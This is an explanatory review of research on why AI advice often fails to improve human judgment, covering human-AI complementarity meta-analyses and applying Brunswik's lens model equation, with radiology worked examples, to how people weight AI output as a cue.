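# Why extra AI advice often fails to improve human judgment

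## What it means for AI advice to fail

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system gives a prediction or recommendation and a person makes the final decision. Developers have built such systems for doctors, lenders, courts and forecasters. For example, a radiologist checks a CT scan for a fracture and forms a first impression. The radiologist then sees the AI's estimate, a 72% probability of a fracture, and looks at the scan again before recording a final answer.

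In research on human judgment, the judge is the person who makes the assessment. The criterion is the true state or outcome that the judgment should match, in this case whether the patient has a fracture. A cue is any evidence available to the judge, such as a dark line on the scan, the patient's age or the site of the pain. The AI's 72% is both a cue and advice, which means an estimate of the criterion from another source. It is an unusual cue because the AI computed it from the same scan that the radiologist has just read.

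The usual hope is that a person and an AI make different mistakes and can correct each other. They achieve complementarity, which some researchers call human-AI synergy, when the human with AI advice does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) write this condition as L(human with AI) < min{L(human), L(AI)}, where L is the average error over a set of cases.

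### Three comparisons

Whether AI advice has failed depends on the baseline. The advised human can be compared with the unaided human, with the AI alone, or with whichever of those two performs better. People often cite a result from one comparison as if it also held for another.

Suppose a hospital tests its radiologists on 1,000 scans. They read 800 correctly without advice and 850 when they see the AI's output, while the AI alone reads 900 correctly. The advice is a success compared with the unaided radiologists, because it adds 50 correct readings, but a failure compared with the better of the two working alone, here the AI, because the hospital would have had 50 more correct readings by using the AI's answers directly.

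In that example the AI alone does better than the human alone, so it makes no difference whether the combination is compared with the AI or with the better of the two. The choice matters when the human is better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment on summarising posts in which people alone wrote summaries that scored 5.8 out of 7, the AI alone scored 4.7, and people who edited the AI's drafts scored 5.5. The combination did better than the AI alone but worse than people alone.

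Outperforming an unaided person is a low bar when the AI is more accurate than that person. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) points out that a person can clear it by copying the AI every time, which raises the question of why the person is there, legal and ethical reasons aside. Much early research had this weakness. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) noted that every study in which explanations of an AI's predictions improved team performance had used an AI significantly more accurate than the human, and argued for complementarity as the goal.

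Complementarity has its own problems as a measure. Ferrario and colleagues observe that nobody can compute it until the truth is known, so a radiologist cannot use it to decide what to do with the scan on the screen. It is also purely relative, so two very poor readers can achieve it by being slightly less poor together. And it usually concerns average accuracy. A referee objected in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the Vaccaro study that institutions keep humans in high-stakes decisions because they worry about rare but serious errors, which an average hides. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a human who prevents such errors may be worth having even where the AI is more accurate on average. Whether human reviewers do prevent them is a separate empirical question.

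### The 2024 meta-analysis

The broadest evidence on all three comparisons comes from the same study by Vaccaro and colleagues, a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many experiments. They searched three databases for English-language work from January 2020 to June 2023 and kept only original experiments that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, and gave enough statistics to calculate an effect size. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

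Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If radiologists' accuracies had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a g of 0.5 would mean a difference of about five points.

| Results included (effect sizes) | Against the unaided human | Against the AI alone | Against the better of the two |
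|---|---|---|---|
| All (370) | 0.64 | 0.30* | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks (336) | 0.65 | 0.22* | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks (34) | 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.19* |
| AI better alone (249) | 0.74 | −0.53 | −0.54 |
| Human better alone (121) | 0.40 | 2.20 | 0.46 |

*Pooled values of g for the human with AI, from Vaccaro and colleagues. Positive values favour the combination. An asterisk marks an estimate whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.*

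People usually perform better with AI advice than without it. The pooled gain is medium to large, and every row of the table shows a gain. The estimate may be somewhat inflated, since small experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when journals favour positive results. The shortfall against the better of the human or the AI working alone shows no such pattern.

The study's pooled estimate favours human-AI teams over the AI alone, but is too imprecise to rule out no difference. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release for the study, misreports this by saying that the teams did not surpass AI systems operating on their own. The estimate combines two opposite results. Teams did clearly worse than the AI where the AI was better than the human, and very much better than the AI where the human was better. Comparing teams with the better of the human and the AI removes the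 easy wins over a weak AI, and the teams then do worse on average.

The results also depended on the kind of task. In decision tasks, where people chose among options or gave a number, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In creation tasks, where people produced something open-ended such as a text or an image, the combination was estimated to do better, but this gain is not statistically significant and rests on 34 effect sizes. The difference between the two kinds of task is significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide because it mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI does well. In most decision tasks, the human and the AI each make the whole decision, and the human then has to choose between their answers.

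Results differ more between cases where the AI alone was better than the human and cases where the human alone was better. The meta-analysis illustrates this with an experiment by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues, in which the interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy (73%) stayed the same across tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI alone. In classifying bird images, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone.

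Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but arithmetic also explains some of the reversal. When the human has the final say, performance starts at the human's own level and the advice raises it. If the human is better than the AI, any improvement counts as complementarity. If the AI is better, the improvement must exceed the AI's lead. Advice improved people's performance by 14 points on hotel reviews and 9 points on bird images, but the hotel review result was still a failure because the AI had led by 18 points. The reversal alone is therefore weak evidence that skilled people use advice more wisely.

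Results also vary widely around the average. Among 315 effect sizes for decision tasks scored by accuracy, the human-AI combination beat the better of the human or AI alone in 140, or 44%. Complementarity is therefore fairly common, but it shouldn't be expected by default. A small part of the average shortfall may come from using the better score as the benchmark, since chance tends to push the higher of two measured scores slightly above its true value.

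The experiments may not have given people a reasonable chance to do well. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the same 74 studies and found that the typical one was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. Only ten studies had any condition with feedback. Compared with the better of the human or the AI alone, the pooled effect was −0.17 without feedback and 0.12 with it, and neither estimate is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its output, with effects of −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it, though the positive figure is again uncertain. No study varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference. Feedback can also be missing outside the laboratory.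 A radiologist, for example, may never hear how a patient's case turned out.

### Evidence since 2023

The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis predate current models by years. Many used simple predictive models, and in some the researchers staged the output instead of using a working AI. Results improved over the period. The pooled effect of combining humans and AI, compared with the better of the two working alone, was −0.56 for papers from 2020 and 0.11 for papers from 2023, though the 2023 figure was not distinguishable from zero. The trend gave some reason to expect further improvement from generative AI.

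Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report a synthesis restricted to generative AI, in which AI agents find and read the studies and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (pooled effect 0.53), but still did worse than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone (−0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Removing outlying experiments shrank this shortfall to −0.20.

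The two syntheses agree on the main pattern, but the new one has much less evidence on complementarity than its size suggests. Only 171 of its 1,955 effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and those experiments may be unusual in other ways. The agents can make mistakes, and the human checks on them were small. Because the synthesis includes only peer-reviewed work, it probably covers older models than the ones people now use.

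The gain that the 2024 analysis found when the human was stronger than the AI may not carry over to generative AI. In the new data, people with AI beat people alone by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where the human was stronger. When the human is stronger, complementarity requires the pair to beat the unaided human. The newer analysis did find better results when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, both in comparison with the unaided human and in comparison with the better of the two. These subgroup findings are exploratory, and Vaccaro and colleagues ask for controlled experiments to test them.

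Medicine shows a similar pattern with less data. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most of them reported benefits for human-AI teams, usually on short-term measures of task performance rather than patient outcomes. For the radiologist's task above, finding fractures on CT, *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* found in pooled results that unaided readers caught 83% of fractures, the AI alone 89% and readers with AI 88%. All three correctly cleared patients without fractures at nearly equal rates. Only three studies tested readers with AI, so the one-point gap between them and the AI alone means little. For language models, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. The estimates of the benefit were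 very imprecise, and clinicians with a model did not always outperform the model alone.

### Candidate explanations

According to Steyvers and Kumar, complementarity can fail either because the potential for it never existed or because the person did not use that potential. Of the 1,000 scans, the radiologists alone get 200 wrong and the AI gets 100 wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on about 20 scans, and someone who always sided with whichever was right would score about 980. If the radiologists also get all of the AI's 100 mistakes wrong, choosing perfectly between the two would score only 900, the same as the AI alone. The observed score of 850 is compatible with either case. Steyvers and Kumar suggest comparing the human's final decisions with a statistical combination of the separate human and AI judgments to see how much better the decisions could have been with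 the same information.

Three explanations for the shortfall run through the research:

- **Overlap:** the advice mostly repeats what the judge already knows, so it has little to add.
- **Inconsistent weighting:** the judge gives the same evidence, including the advice, different weight from one case to the next, and the resulting noise uses up some of the gain.
- **Misplaced trust:** the judge relies on the advice too much, too little or in the wrong cases.

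Overlap, erratic weighting and misplaced trust can act together. A radiologist whose reading overlaps heavily with the AI's will disagree with it on few scans, and the advice can change the answer only on those. Erratic weighting or misplaced trust on those scans can then waste the little benefit the advice could have brought. Overlap can also increase misplaced trust, because agreement between two readings of the same evidence looks like independent confirmation. In the mathematical model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), when people make this mistake under high overlap, either the human alone or the AI alone always does better than the human with AI assistance. Accuracy scores alone cannot separate the three explanations, but the lens model can help by splitting a judge's accuracy into measurable parts.

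## The lens model equation with AI output as an added cue

The lens model comes from research on perception. The psychologist Egon Brunswik wanted to know how people use the light that reaches the eye to judge things they cannot observe directly, such as an object's distance. *Brunswik's Lens Model*, by Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, traces the idea to a hand-drawn figure in the notebooks of Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider. Brunswik added experiments and measurement.

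Brunswik's lens model places cues between the criterion, which is the truth being judged, and the person's judgment. Each cue has one link to the criterion, which is how closely the two are related, and another to the judgment, which is how much the judge uses the cue. A dark line on a CT scan, for example, has some relation to whether the patient has a fracture and some relation to what the radiologist decides, and the two may differ. The judge is accurate to the extent that these links match across all the cues. Both sides also contain uncertainty. A blood vessel can leave a line that looks like a fracture, and a radiologist who sees the same scan twice may give two different answers.

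The psychologist Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinical judgment in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median correlation was 0.47. That figure alone can't show whether inkblot responses carry little information about intelligence or whether the psychologists used it badly. Separating the two explanations requires one model of how the four features relate to IQ and another of how the psychologists used them.

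### Two regressions and one equation

In 1964, papers by Hammond, Hursch and Todd and by Hursch, Hammond and Hursch turned the picture into statistics. Tucker reworked their result in a three-page note, *A suggested alternative formulation in the developments by Hursch, Hammond, and Hursch* (1964). The method needs a set of cases for which researchers know the cues, the truth and the judge's answers. They then fit two linear regressions to the same k cues. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, write them in this form:

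Y_e = β_e1 X_1 + … + β_ek X_k + ε_e

Y_s = β_s1 X_1 + … + β_sk X_k + ε_s

Y_e is the criterion, Y_s is the judgment, and X_1 to X_k are the cues. The β_e weights best predict the criterion, and the β_s weights best predict the judge's answers. The β_s weights only describe how the answers vary with the cues, so the judge need not compute a weighted sum mentally. The errors ε_e and ε_s are the parts of Y_e and Y_s that the cues leave unexplained. Ŷ_e and Ŷ_s are the weighted sums without the errors.

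The lens model equation follows in a few steps. Rescale the criterion and the judgments so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their correlation then equals their covariance:

r_a = cov(Ŷ_e + ε_e, Ŷ_s + ε_s)

Multiplying out gives four covariances. Least-squares regression leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every cue, and therefore with any weighted sum of the cues. Both regressions use the same cues, so cov(Ŷ_e, ε_s) and cov(ε_e, Ŷ_s) are zero, which leaves

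r_a = cov(Ŷ_e, Ŷ_s) + cov(ε_e, ε_s)

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The standard deviation of Ŷ_e is R_e, because R_e² is the share of the criterion's variance that the cues explain, and the standard deviation of ε_e is √(1 − R_e²). The same holds on the judge's side with R_s. Substituting these gives the equation:

r_a = G R_e R_s + C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²)

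Its terms are:

- r_a, achievement: the correlation between the judgments and the criterion.
- R_e, task predictability: how well the best linear combination of the cues predicts the criterion. It depends on the task and the cues, not on the judge.
- R_s, consistency: how well a linear combination of the cues predicts the judge's own answers.
- G, matching: the correlation between Ŷ_e and Ŷ_s. It is 1 if the judge's weights are proportional to the best ones.
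- C, the unmodeled component: the correlation between ε_e and ε_s, the parts of the criterion and of the judgments that the cues do not explain.

The product G R_e R_s is the linear part of achievement. None of its three factors can exceed 1, so if C is zero, achievement can be no higher than the lowest of them. Even if a judge weights the cues perfectly (G = 1), achievement is limited when the judge applies those weights inconsistently (low R_s) or the cues predict the outcome poorly (low R_e).

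*Represented but misread* (2026) tested language models as judges of whether a human or an AI had written short chat messages. The human messages contained more long words and more adjectives, but several models treated both as signs of AI authorship, so their weights had the wrong sign. Matching (G) ranged from .15 to .83 across the models. Post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, lowered G from .83 to .26 in one model and raised it from .17 to .53 in another.

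C is harder to interpret because it reflects everything that the linear models leave out. Karelaia and Hogarth name two sources of C, which are cues that the researchers omitted and cues that have nonlinear effects. For example, a radiologist who saw the patient limp into the room has valid information that is not on the scan. *You don't know what this means to me* reports a more direct test, in which people predicted whether they would later remember items. They gave higher predictions to personally significant items, and they did remember those items better. Adding familiarity from an earlier encounter as a cue did not reduce C, but adding personal significance did, so part of C came from knowledge that only the judge had.

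### Adding the AI's output

To study advice, researchers can enter the AI's output as one more cue in both regressions. In the population, adding this cue cannot lower R_e, because the criterion regression can always give it a weight of zero. R_e rises whenever the output contains linear information about the criterion that the other cues lack. But the radiologist's judgments change now that there is also the AI's output to weigh, so G, R_s and C can each fall.

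Advice improves achievement only if the rise in R_e outweighs any losses elsewhere. Marking the values with advice by a prime and leaving C aside, the condition is

(R_e′ / R_e) × (G′ / G) × (R_s′ / R_s) > 1

In Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis, the averages are G = .81, R_s = .80 and R_e = .79. With these values, the linear part of achievement is .81 × .80 × .79, or about .51. If an AI's output raised R_e to .85 while G and R_s stayed the same, the linear part would rise to about .55. But if G fell to .75, the linear part would be .75 × .80 × .85, which is again about .51. The same would happen if G stayed at .81 and R_s fell to .74. In both cases the cues would predict the criterion better, but the judge would be no more accurate.

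The exact break-even value of G is .753, which is also the value for a judge who ignores the AI. This judge's answers don't change, so achievement stays the same. But the best combination of the cues now includes the AI's output and the judge's combination does not, so the two agree less. The new G is the old G times R_e / R_e′, or .81 × .79 / .85 = .753. A fall in G after researchers add the AI to the model is therefore not evidence that the advice made the judge worse, because G also falls when the judge ignores the advice.

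That calculation assumes that the AI's output doesn't help predict the errors ε_s in the judge's answers, but often it does. A radiologist may respond to a texture in the bone that the researchers left off their list of cues, and an AI trained on scans may pick up the same texture. Adding the AI's output to the regressions then moves this knowledge from C to the linear part of the equation, even if the radiologist never saw the output. To avoid mistaking this shift for an effect of advice, researchers can also include the AI's output in the regressions for the unaided judgments before comparing unaided and advised judgments.

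### Copying the AI

With AI advice, a judge can match their own unaided accuracy and still do much worse than the AI alone. The simplest way to match the AI is to copy it. The judge's answers are then a perfect linear function of one of the cues, so R_s = 1. This makes √(1 − R_s²) zero, so the term containing C drops out and the equation reduces to G R_e.

Matching is now the correlation between the AI's output and Ŷ_e, the best combination of all the cues. Because ε_e is uncorrelated with every cue, including the AI's output, the AI can correlate with the criterion only through Ŷ_e. Its own accuracy, r_AI, must therefore equal G × R_e, which gives

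G = r_AI / R_e and r_a = (r_AI / R_e) × R_e × 1 = r_AI

Suppose the AI in the example has an accuracy of .80. A judge who copies the AI has G = .80 / .85, or .94, and an achievement of .80, compared with .51 for the judge who broke even. The copier gives up the .05 that the best fixed combination would have added, along with any private knowledge that C could have captured.

Doing better than the copier takes unusual consistency. If R_s stayed at .80, even perfect weights would give only .85 × .80 = .68, and matching the copier would take a C of about .38. In practice, R_s is likely to rise as someone relies more on the AI, because their answers then follow a single visible number. But a judge who weights the AI sensibly on average can still do worse than the AI alone if they apply those weights inconsistently.

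The full equation needs a list of cues, which is hard to write for an image or a long text. One alternative is to treat the person's first answer as a cue alongside the AI's output. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) fits the judge's side of such a model, using forecasts that participants made before and after seeing recommendations. When the recommendations came from two AI systems, an "enterprise AI" and a "personal AI", the fitted weights were .35 on the participants' own first forecast, .37 on the enterprise AI and .28 on the personal AI.

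Those weights describe how people used the advice, but judging whether they used it well requires the other regression, which predicts the criterion from the same three numbers. In this version of the model, R_e is the accuracy of the best fixed weighting of human and AI, so it can serve as the statistical benchmark that Steyvers and Kumar recommended.

Even the average weight on advice depends on how researchers calculate it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* used a pooled regression and estimated a weight of .55 on the personal AI's advice when participants saw one recommendation. The more common measure is weight of advice, the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the gap between the advice and their first forecast. The average weight of advice across participants was .41. The regression gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the first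 forecast, and the average excluded rounds with very small gaps.

### The explanations in terms of the equation

Each explanation for the failure of advice has a different expected effect on the equation.

| What goes wrong or right | Term | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| The AI repeats what the other cues already contain (overlap) | R_e | Rises little or not at all |
| The judge weights the same evidence differently from case to case | R_s | Falls |
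| The judge gives the AI too much or too little weight on average | G | Falls |
| Trust in the AI varies without a good reason | R_s | Falls |
| Trust in the AI varies with whether it is correct | C | Can rise |

Overlap limits how much any judge could gain, however skilled, and the other rows concern how much of that gain the judge achieves. The equation has no separate term for misplaced trust. If a judge consistently trusts the AI too much or too little, the average weight is wrong, which lowers G. If trust varies with mood or tiredness, the effect looks the same as any other inconsistency.

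To see how trust can affect C, suppose a judge gives the AI's output A an average weight w, plus an amount v that varies by case. The linear regression captures w. If v is unrelated to the cues, vA becomes part of the error ε_s, and R_s falls. If v is random, vA is unrelated to ε_e and adds nothing to achievement. If v is high when the AI points in the right direction and low when it misleads, vA is positively correlated with ε_e, and C rises.

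Selective reliance (following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong) can therefore lower consistency while improving accuracy. With R_e = .85 and G = .81, a fall in R_s from .80 to .70 lowers achievement by about .07, and a rise in C from zero to .18 offsets that loss. A low R_s is a warning sign, but it is evidence of a fault only if C has not risen.

For yes-or-no decisions, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates readiness to take advice from the ability to tell good advice from bad. It uses a formula based on four quantities. The human alone is correct with probability p_H and the AI with probability p_AI. HR is the share of cases in which the human takes the AI's advice when the human is wrong and the AI is right. FAR is the share in which the human takes the advice when the human is right and the AI is wrong. If the two err independently, the advised human's accuracy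 is

p_H p_AI + p_H (1 − p_AI)(1 − FAR) + (1 − p_H) p_AI HR

In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the radiologists read 80% correctly alone, the AI 90%, and the radiologists with advice 85%. If the radiologists' and AI's errors are independent, both are right on 72% of scans, only the radiologist on 8%, and only the AI on 18%. A radiologist who flipped a coin at every disagreement would have an HR and FAR of .5 and an accuracy of 72% + 4% + 9% = 85%. The improvement from 80% to 85% therefore requires no skill at telling good advice from bad. Following the AI every time would give 90%. Exceeding 90% does require that skill. With HR at .9 and FAR still at .5, accuracy would be about 92%.

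Changing how often people follow advice does not necessarily change how well they choose which advice to follow. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested four ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right on 75% of the items. Participants followed the AI more often in some conditions than in others, but richer interfaces did not help them distinguish correct advice from flawed advice. In the lens model, this would change the average weight on the AI and leave C roughly unchanged. Whether a different average weight helps depends on whether the AI is better than the person.

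### What a correlation misses

Achievement is a correlation, so it isn't affected by the general level or spread of someone's answers. This is convenient when the judgments and the criterion have different units. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* describes a study that compared physicians' judgments of the severity of Hodgkin's disease, based on biopsy slides, with months of survival. But sometimes the number itself matters. If one radiologist's probabilities are always ten points higher than another's, both have the same r_a, though one may send many more patients for treatment.

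Stewart and Lusk (1994), in *Seven components of judgmental forecasting skill*, deal with this by combining the lens model with a measure from weather forecasting. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier skill score compares it with the score of a forecaster who always gives the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and someone no better than the base rate has a skill of 0. With m for the mean and s for the standard deviation of the judgments (subscript s) and of the criterion (subscript e), the skill score is

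skill = r_a² − (r_a − s_s / s_e)² − ((m_s − m_e) / s_e)²

Of the two subtracted terms, conditional bias penalizes answers that vary too much or too little for the judge's accuracy, and unconditional bias penalizes answers that are too high or too low on average. A squared correlation leaves out both penalties, so *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification* concludes that it measures potential skill rather than actual skill.

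Suppose that half of a set of scans show a fracture, so that m_e and s_e are both .50. A radiologist's probabilities correlate .60 with the truth but average .60, with a standard deviation of .40. Potential skill is .36. The bias in the mean and the bias in the spread each lower skill by .04, leaving an actual skill of .28. If AI advice brought the radiologist's mean down to .50 and the spread down to .30, skill would rise to .36 and the Brier score would improve from .18 to .16. Achievement would still be .60, so the benefit of the advice would not appear in the lens model equation alone.

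The other five of Stewart and Lusk's components break the correlation into finer parts. In effect, they divide R_e into environmental predictability and the fidelity of the information system, and R_s into the reliability of information acquisition and the reliability of information processing. The fifth is the match between environment and forecaster. A blurred scan reduces fidelity, even if a sharp one would have settled the question. Reading the same feature differently on two occasions is unreliable acquisition, while reading it the same way but giving it a different weight is unreliable processing. An AI output of 72% is hard to misread, so inconsistency in its use is likely to come mainly from processing. But C is not among the seven components, so the decomposition has no separate term for selective reliance.

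### Limits of the method

Both regressions are linear. Earlier research summarised in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) found that linear models tend to fit human judgments well and that nonlinear patterns usually explain little of the variation. Linear models may fit less well when people use advice. Someone who consistently accepts the AI's number when it is close to their own and dismisses it when it is far away will still get a low R_s from a linear regression. Showing people some cases twice helps to distinguish a nonlinear rule from inconsistency, because a judge with a stable nonlinear rule gives the same answer both times.

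Small samples also make the regression estimates less precise. In *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements*, Yang, Thompson and colleagues (2013) asked 97 experienced and student nurses whether patients were at risk of acute deterioration. Each nurse judged 25 scenarios, five of them repeats, from five cues such as heart rate and respiration rate. A common rule of thumb calls for five to ten scenarios per cue, which would be at least 25 distinct patients, but the nurses saw only 20. Many of the regressions had such large standard errors that the researchers dropped the cue that overlapped most with the others, the patient's level of consciousness.

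The nurses' answers were also yes or no, so Yang and colleagues used logistic regression. The errors of one logistic model can correlate with the predictions of the other, so the covariances that vanish in the linear derivation remain, and their version of the equation has G and three separate C terms. The nurses judged the same scenarios on paper and on a computerised patient simulator. Achievement and G were both lower on the simulator, while consistency was similar, so a lens model analysis of AI advice on written vignettes may not apply to a ward.

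Adding an AI's output as a cue increases the overlap between cues, because the AI often computes its output from cues already in the regression. In the nursing study, correlations of about .5 to .6 between pairs of cues contributed to the unstable estimates, and an AI's output may correlate even more strongly with the cues it uses. It is then hard to tell from the regression whether a judge followed the AI or read the scan and reached the same answer. Experiments that vary the AI's output independently of the case can separate the two, but they show people advice that no real system would give.

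Matching may be the least secure of the estimates. Researchers normally fit two regressions for each participant and correlate their predictions. With few cases, each regression fits some of the noise, which inflates R_e and R_s. But the equation holds exactly in every sample, and r_a does not depend on which cues the researcher enters, so G or C must be lower to compensate. Adding an AI's output as a cue gives each regression another weight to estimate, so some of the fall in G that follows may be an artefact. As a check, *Represented but misread* also reports cross-validated values, with the weights estimated on one part of the data and tested on another.

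Leipold, Schnuerch and Bröder's *Hierarchical Extension of the Brunswik Lens Model* proposes a different remedy, a hierarchical model that estimates all participants' weights together and pulls each person's noisy estimates towards the group average. In their simulations, it recovered the true G more accurately than person-by-person regressions, especially when the models lacked a relevant cue. They also reanalysed five datasets in which people predicted what they would remember. The hierarchical model and the separate regressions gave different values of G, mainly because of the pull towards the average, which suggests that the separate regressions had overfitted and made people's matching look worse than it was.

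The full paper on the method, *Unbiasing the Measurement of Judgment Accuracy*, extends the simulations to omitted interactions and nonlinear relationships and finds that the conventional estimate of G can be severely biased. It also reanalyzes judgments about how healthy foods are. If underestimation is common outside memory research, the older literature overstates how badly people weight their cues, and the G of .81 in the worked example is too low.

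Trials of AI advice can have the same problem. Berger and colleagues found that a typical experiment gave each person about 30 cases. With five ordinary cues plus the AI's output, that is five cases per cue, the minimum under the rule of thumb. A hierarchical model would help, but it works best when participants resemble one another. If some people copy the AI and others ignore it, the model pulls everyone's estimated weights towards the average, and the resulting weights describe neither group.

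## What happened when judges were given more information

An extra cue never makes an ideal judge's decisions worse, but a real judge has to find a suitable weight for it and apply that weight consistently. For decades before people were offered AI advice, psychologists measured how well they do this.

### Achievement across 259 tasks

Karelaia and Hogarth pooled lens model studies from 1954 to 2006. The figures here come from their 2007 working paper, which covers 259 task environments from 78 papers; the version published in 2008 covers 249 environments. A task environment is one kind of case with its own cues and criterion, such as forecasting hail from features of a radar scan. The working paper covers almost 320,000 judgments, with an average of 19 people per environment and 88 cases per person.

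Mean achievement (r_a) was .55, and the mean unmodeled component (C) was .05. The other means were those used in the earlier worked example, .81 for matching (G), .80 for consistency (R_s) and .79 for task predictability (R_e). The median G was higher, at .91, so in most tasks people weighted the cues nearly as well as they could have, and a minority of tasks with poor matching pulled the mean down. On average, wrong weights and inconsistency each reduced achievement by about a fifth of what the cues would allow, so neither stands out as the main fault.

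Across environments, accuracy (r_a) was more closely correlated with how well judges weighted the cues (G, .77) than with how consistent their judgments were (R_s, .52) or how predictable the task was (R_e, .40). This is partly because G varied more across environments than R_s or R_e did. But G and R_s were also almost unrelated to R_e, so people did about as well in noisy tasks as in predictable ones, relative to what the cues allowed.

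### More cues and more redundant cues

| Environments (number) | r_a | G | R_s | R_e | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cues (69) | .63 | .88 | .79 | .79 | .07 |
| Three cues (90) | .55 | .88 | .81 | .80 | .00 |
| More than three cues (97) | .51 | .71 | .81 | .79 | .08 |
| No redundancy (106) | .61 | .89 | .81 | .82 | .03 |
| Some redundancy (78) | .53 | .78 | .83 | .79 | .03 |
| High redundancy (25) | .54 | .76 | .80 | .76 | .10 |
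| Novices (200) | .56 | .83 | .79 | .81 | .03 |
| Some training (29) | .59 | .84 | .85 | .72 | .09 |
| Experts (27) | .49 | .68 | .83 | .74 | .17 |

*Mean values from Karelaia and Hogarth's working paper.*

Matching fell from .88 with two or three cues to .71 with more than three, while consistency hardly changed. People with many cues seem to have applied their weights as consistently as people with few, but the weights were further from the best ones. Achievement was significantly lower with more than three cues than with two. The difference between three cues and more than three was not significant, because a higher C partly offset the poorer matching.

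This comparison is weaker evidence about added information than it looks, because the tasks themselves differ. Adding cues to a single task would have raised task predictability (R_e) or left it unchanged. Here, the tasks with many cues were no more predictable than those with two, so their judges had more to weigh without any potential gain in accuracy. Overfitting may also account for some of the drop in G.

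Redundancy is the degree to which the cues correlate with one another. Average achievement was lower in environments with some redundancy (.53) or high redundancy (.54) than in those with none (.61). Average G was also lower, at .78 and .76 compared with .89. Brunswik, by contrast, thought redundancy was useful, because a person who misses one cue can use another that carries the same information.

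But environments with more than three cues were also more likely to have redundant ones. Only 15% of them had no redundancy, compared with 56% of those with two cues and 80% of those with three. To isolate the effect of redundancy, Karelaia and Hogarth ran regressions that held the number of cues, R_e and C constant. Redundancy then had no significant effect on achievement or consistency. It still had a negative effect on matching (p = .009), but the evidence for this was weaker under a different estimation method (p = .072). There is no evidence here that redundant cues help, and only moderate evidence that they make it harder to weight cues well. A separate problem is that judges can mistake agreement between redundant cues for confirmation.

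In some studies researchers gave people the value of each cue, and in others people worked out the values themselves, for instance by reading a scan. An AI's output is always a supplied cue. Among tasks with more than three cues, achievement was .46 when researchers supplied the values and .62 when people found them. People who found the values themselves had better matching (.80 against .67) but lower consistency (.75 against .83). The studies also differed in other ways, so how people got the cues may not explain these results.

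The tasks also differed in how the cues should be weighted. When all cues should have counted equally, achievement averaged .66. When each cue should have counted more than all the less important ones combined, achievement was .51 and consistency fell to .74. Adding an accurate AI could create the second kind of task, because its output may need more weight than everything else on the screen combined.

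### Expertise and feedback

Experts' achievement did not differ significantly from novices' (r_a of .49 against .56), but their matching was significantly lower (.68 against .83). They also worked on less predictable tasks, and their C was much higher (.17 against .03), which suggests that they used valid information or nonlinear rules that the researchers' models left out. When Karelaia and Hogarth held R_e and C constant, the difference in matching disappeared and experts were more consistent than novices. These findings are tentative because they rest on only 27 expert environments. The high C is the most relevant finding for complementarity, because an AI that sees only the listed cues can't supply what C captures.

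Practice made a larger difference. Achievement averaged .60 in environments where people had repeated blocks of trials and .44 where they did not, and the advantage persisted after controls for R_e and C. Karelaia and Hogarth measured improvement with G × R_s, which separates the judge's skill from the predictability of the task. It rose by .20 over an average of 103 trials.

What people learn from depends on the kind of feedback:

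- **Outcome feedback** gives the correct answer after each judgment.
- **Cognitive feedback** describes the judge's own weights.
- **Task information** describes the true relations between the cues and the criterion, such as the best weights.

G × R_s rose by .17 with outcome feedback, .25 with cognitive feedback and .35 with task information. It also rose by .28 in the ten environments with no feedback. These raw gains are misleading because people who started lower had more room to improve, and the groups with task information started lowest. After controls for starting level and task features, only task information reliably helped, and outcome feedback had no detectable effect.

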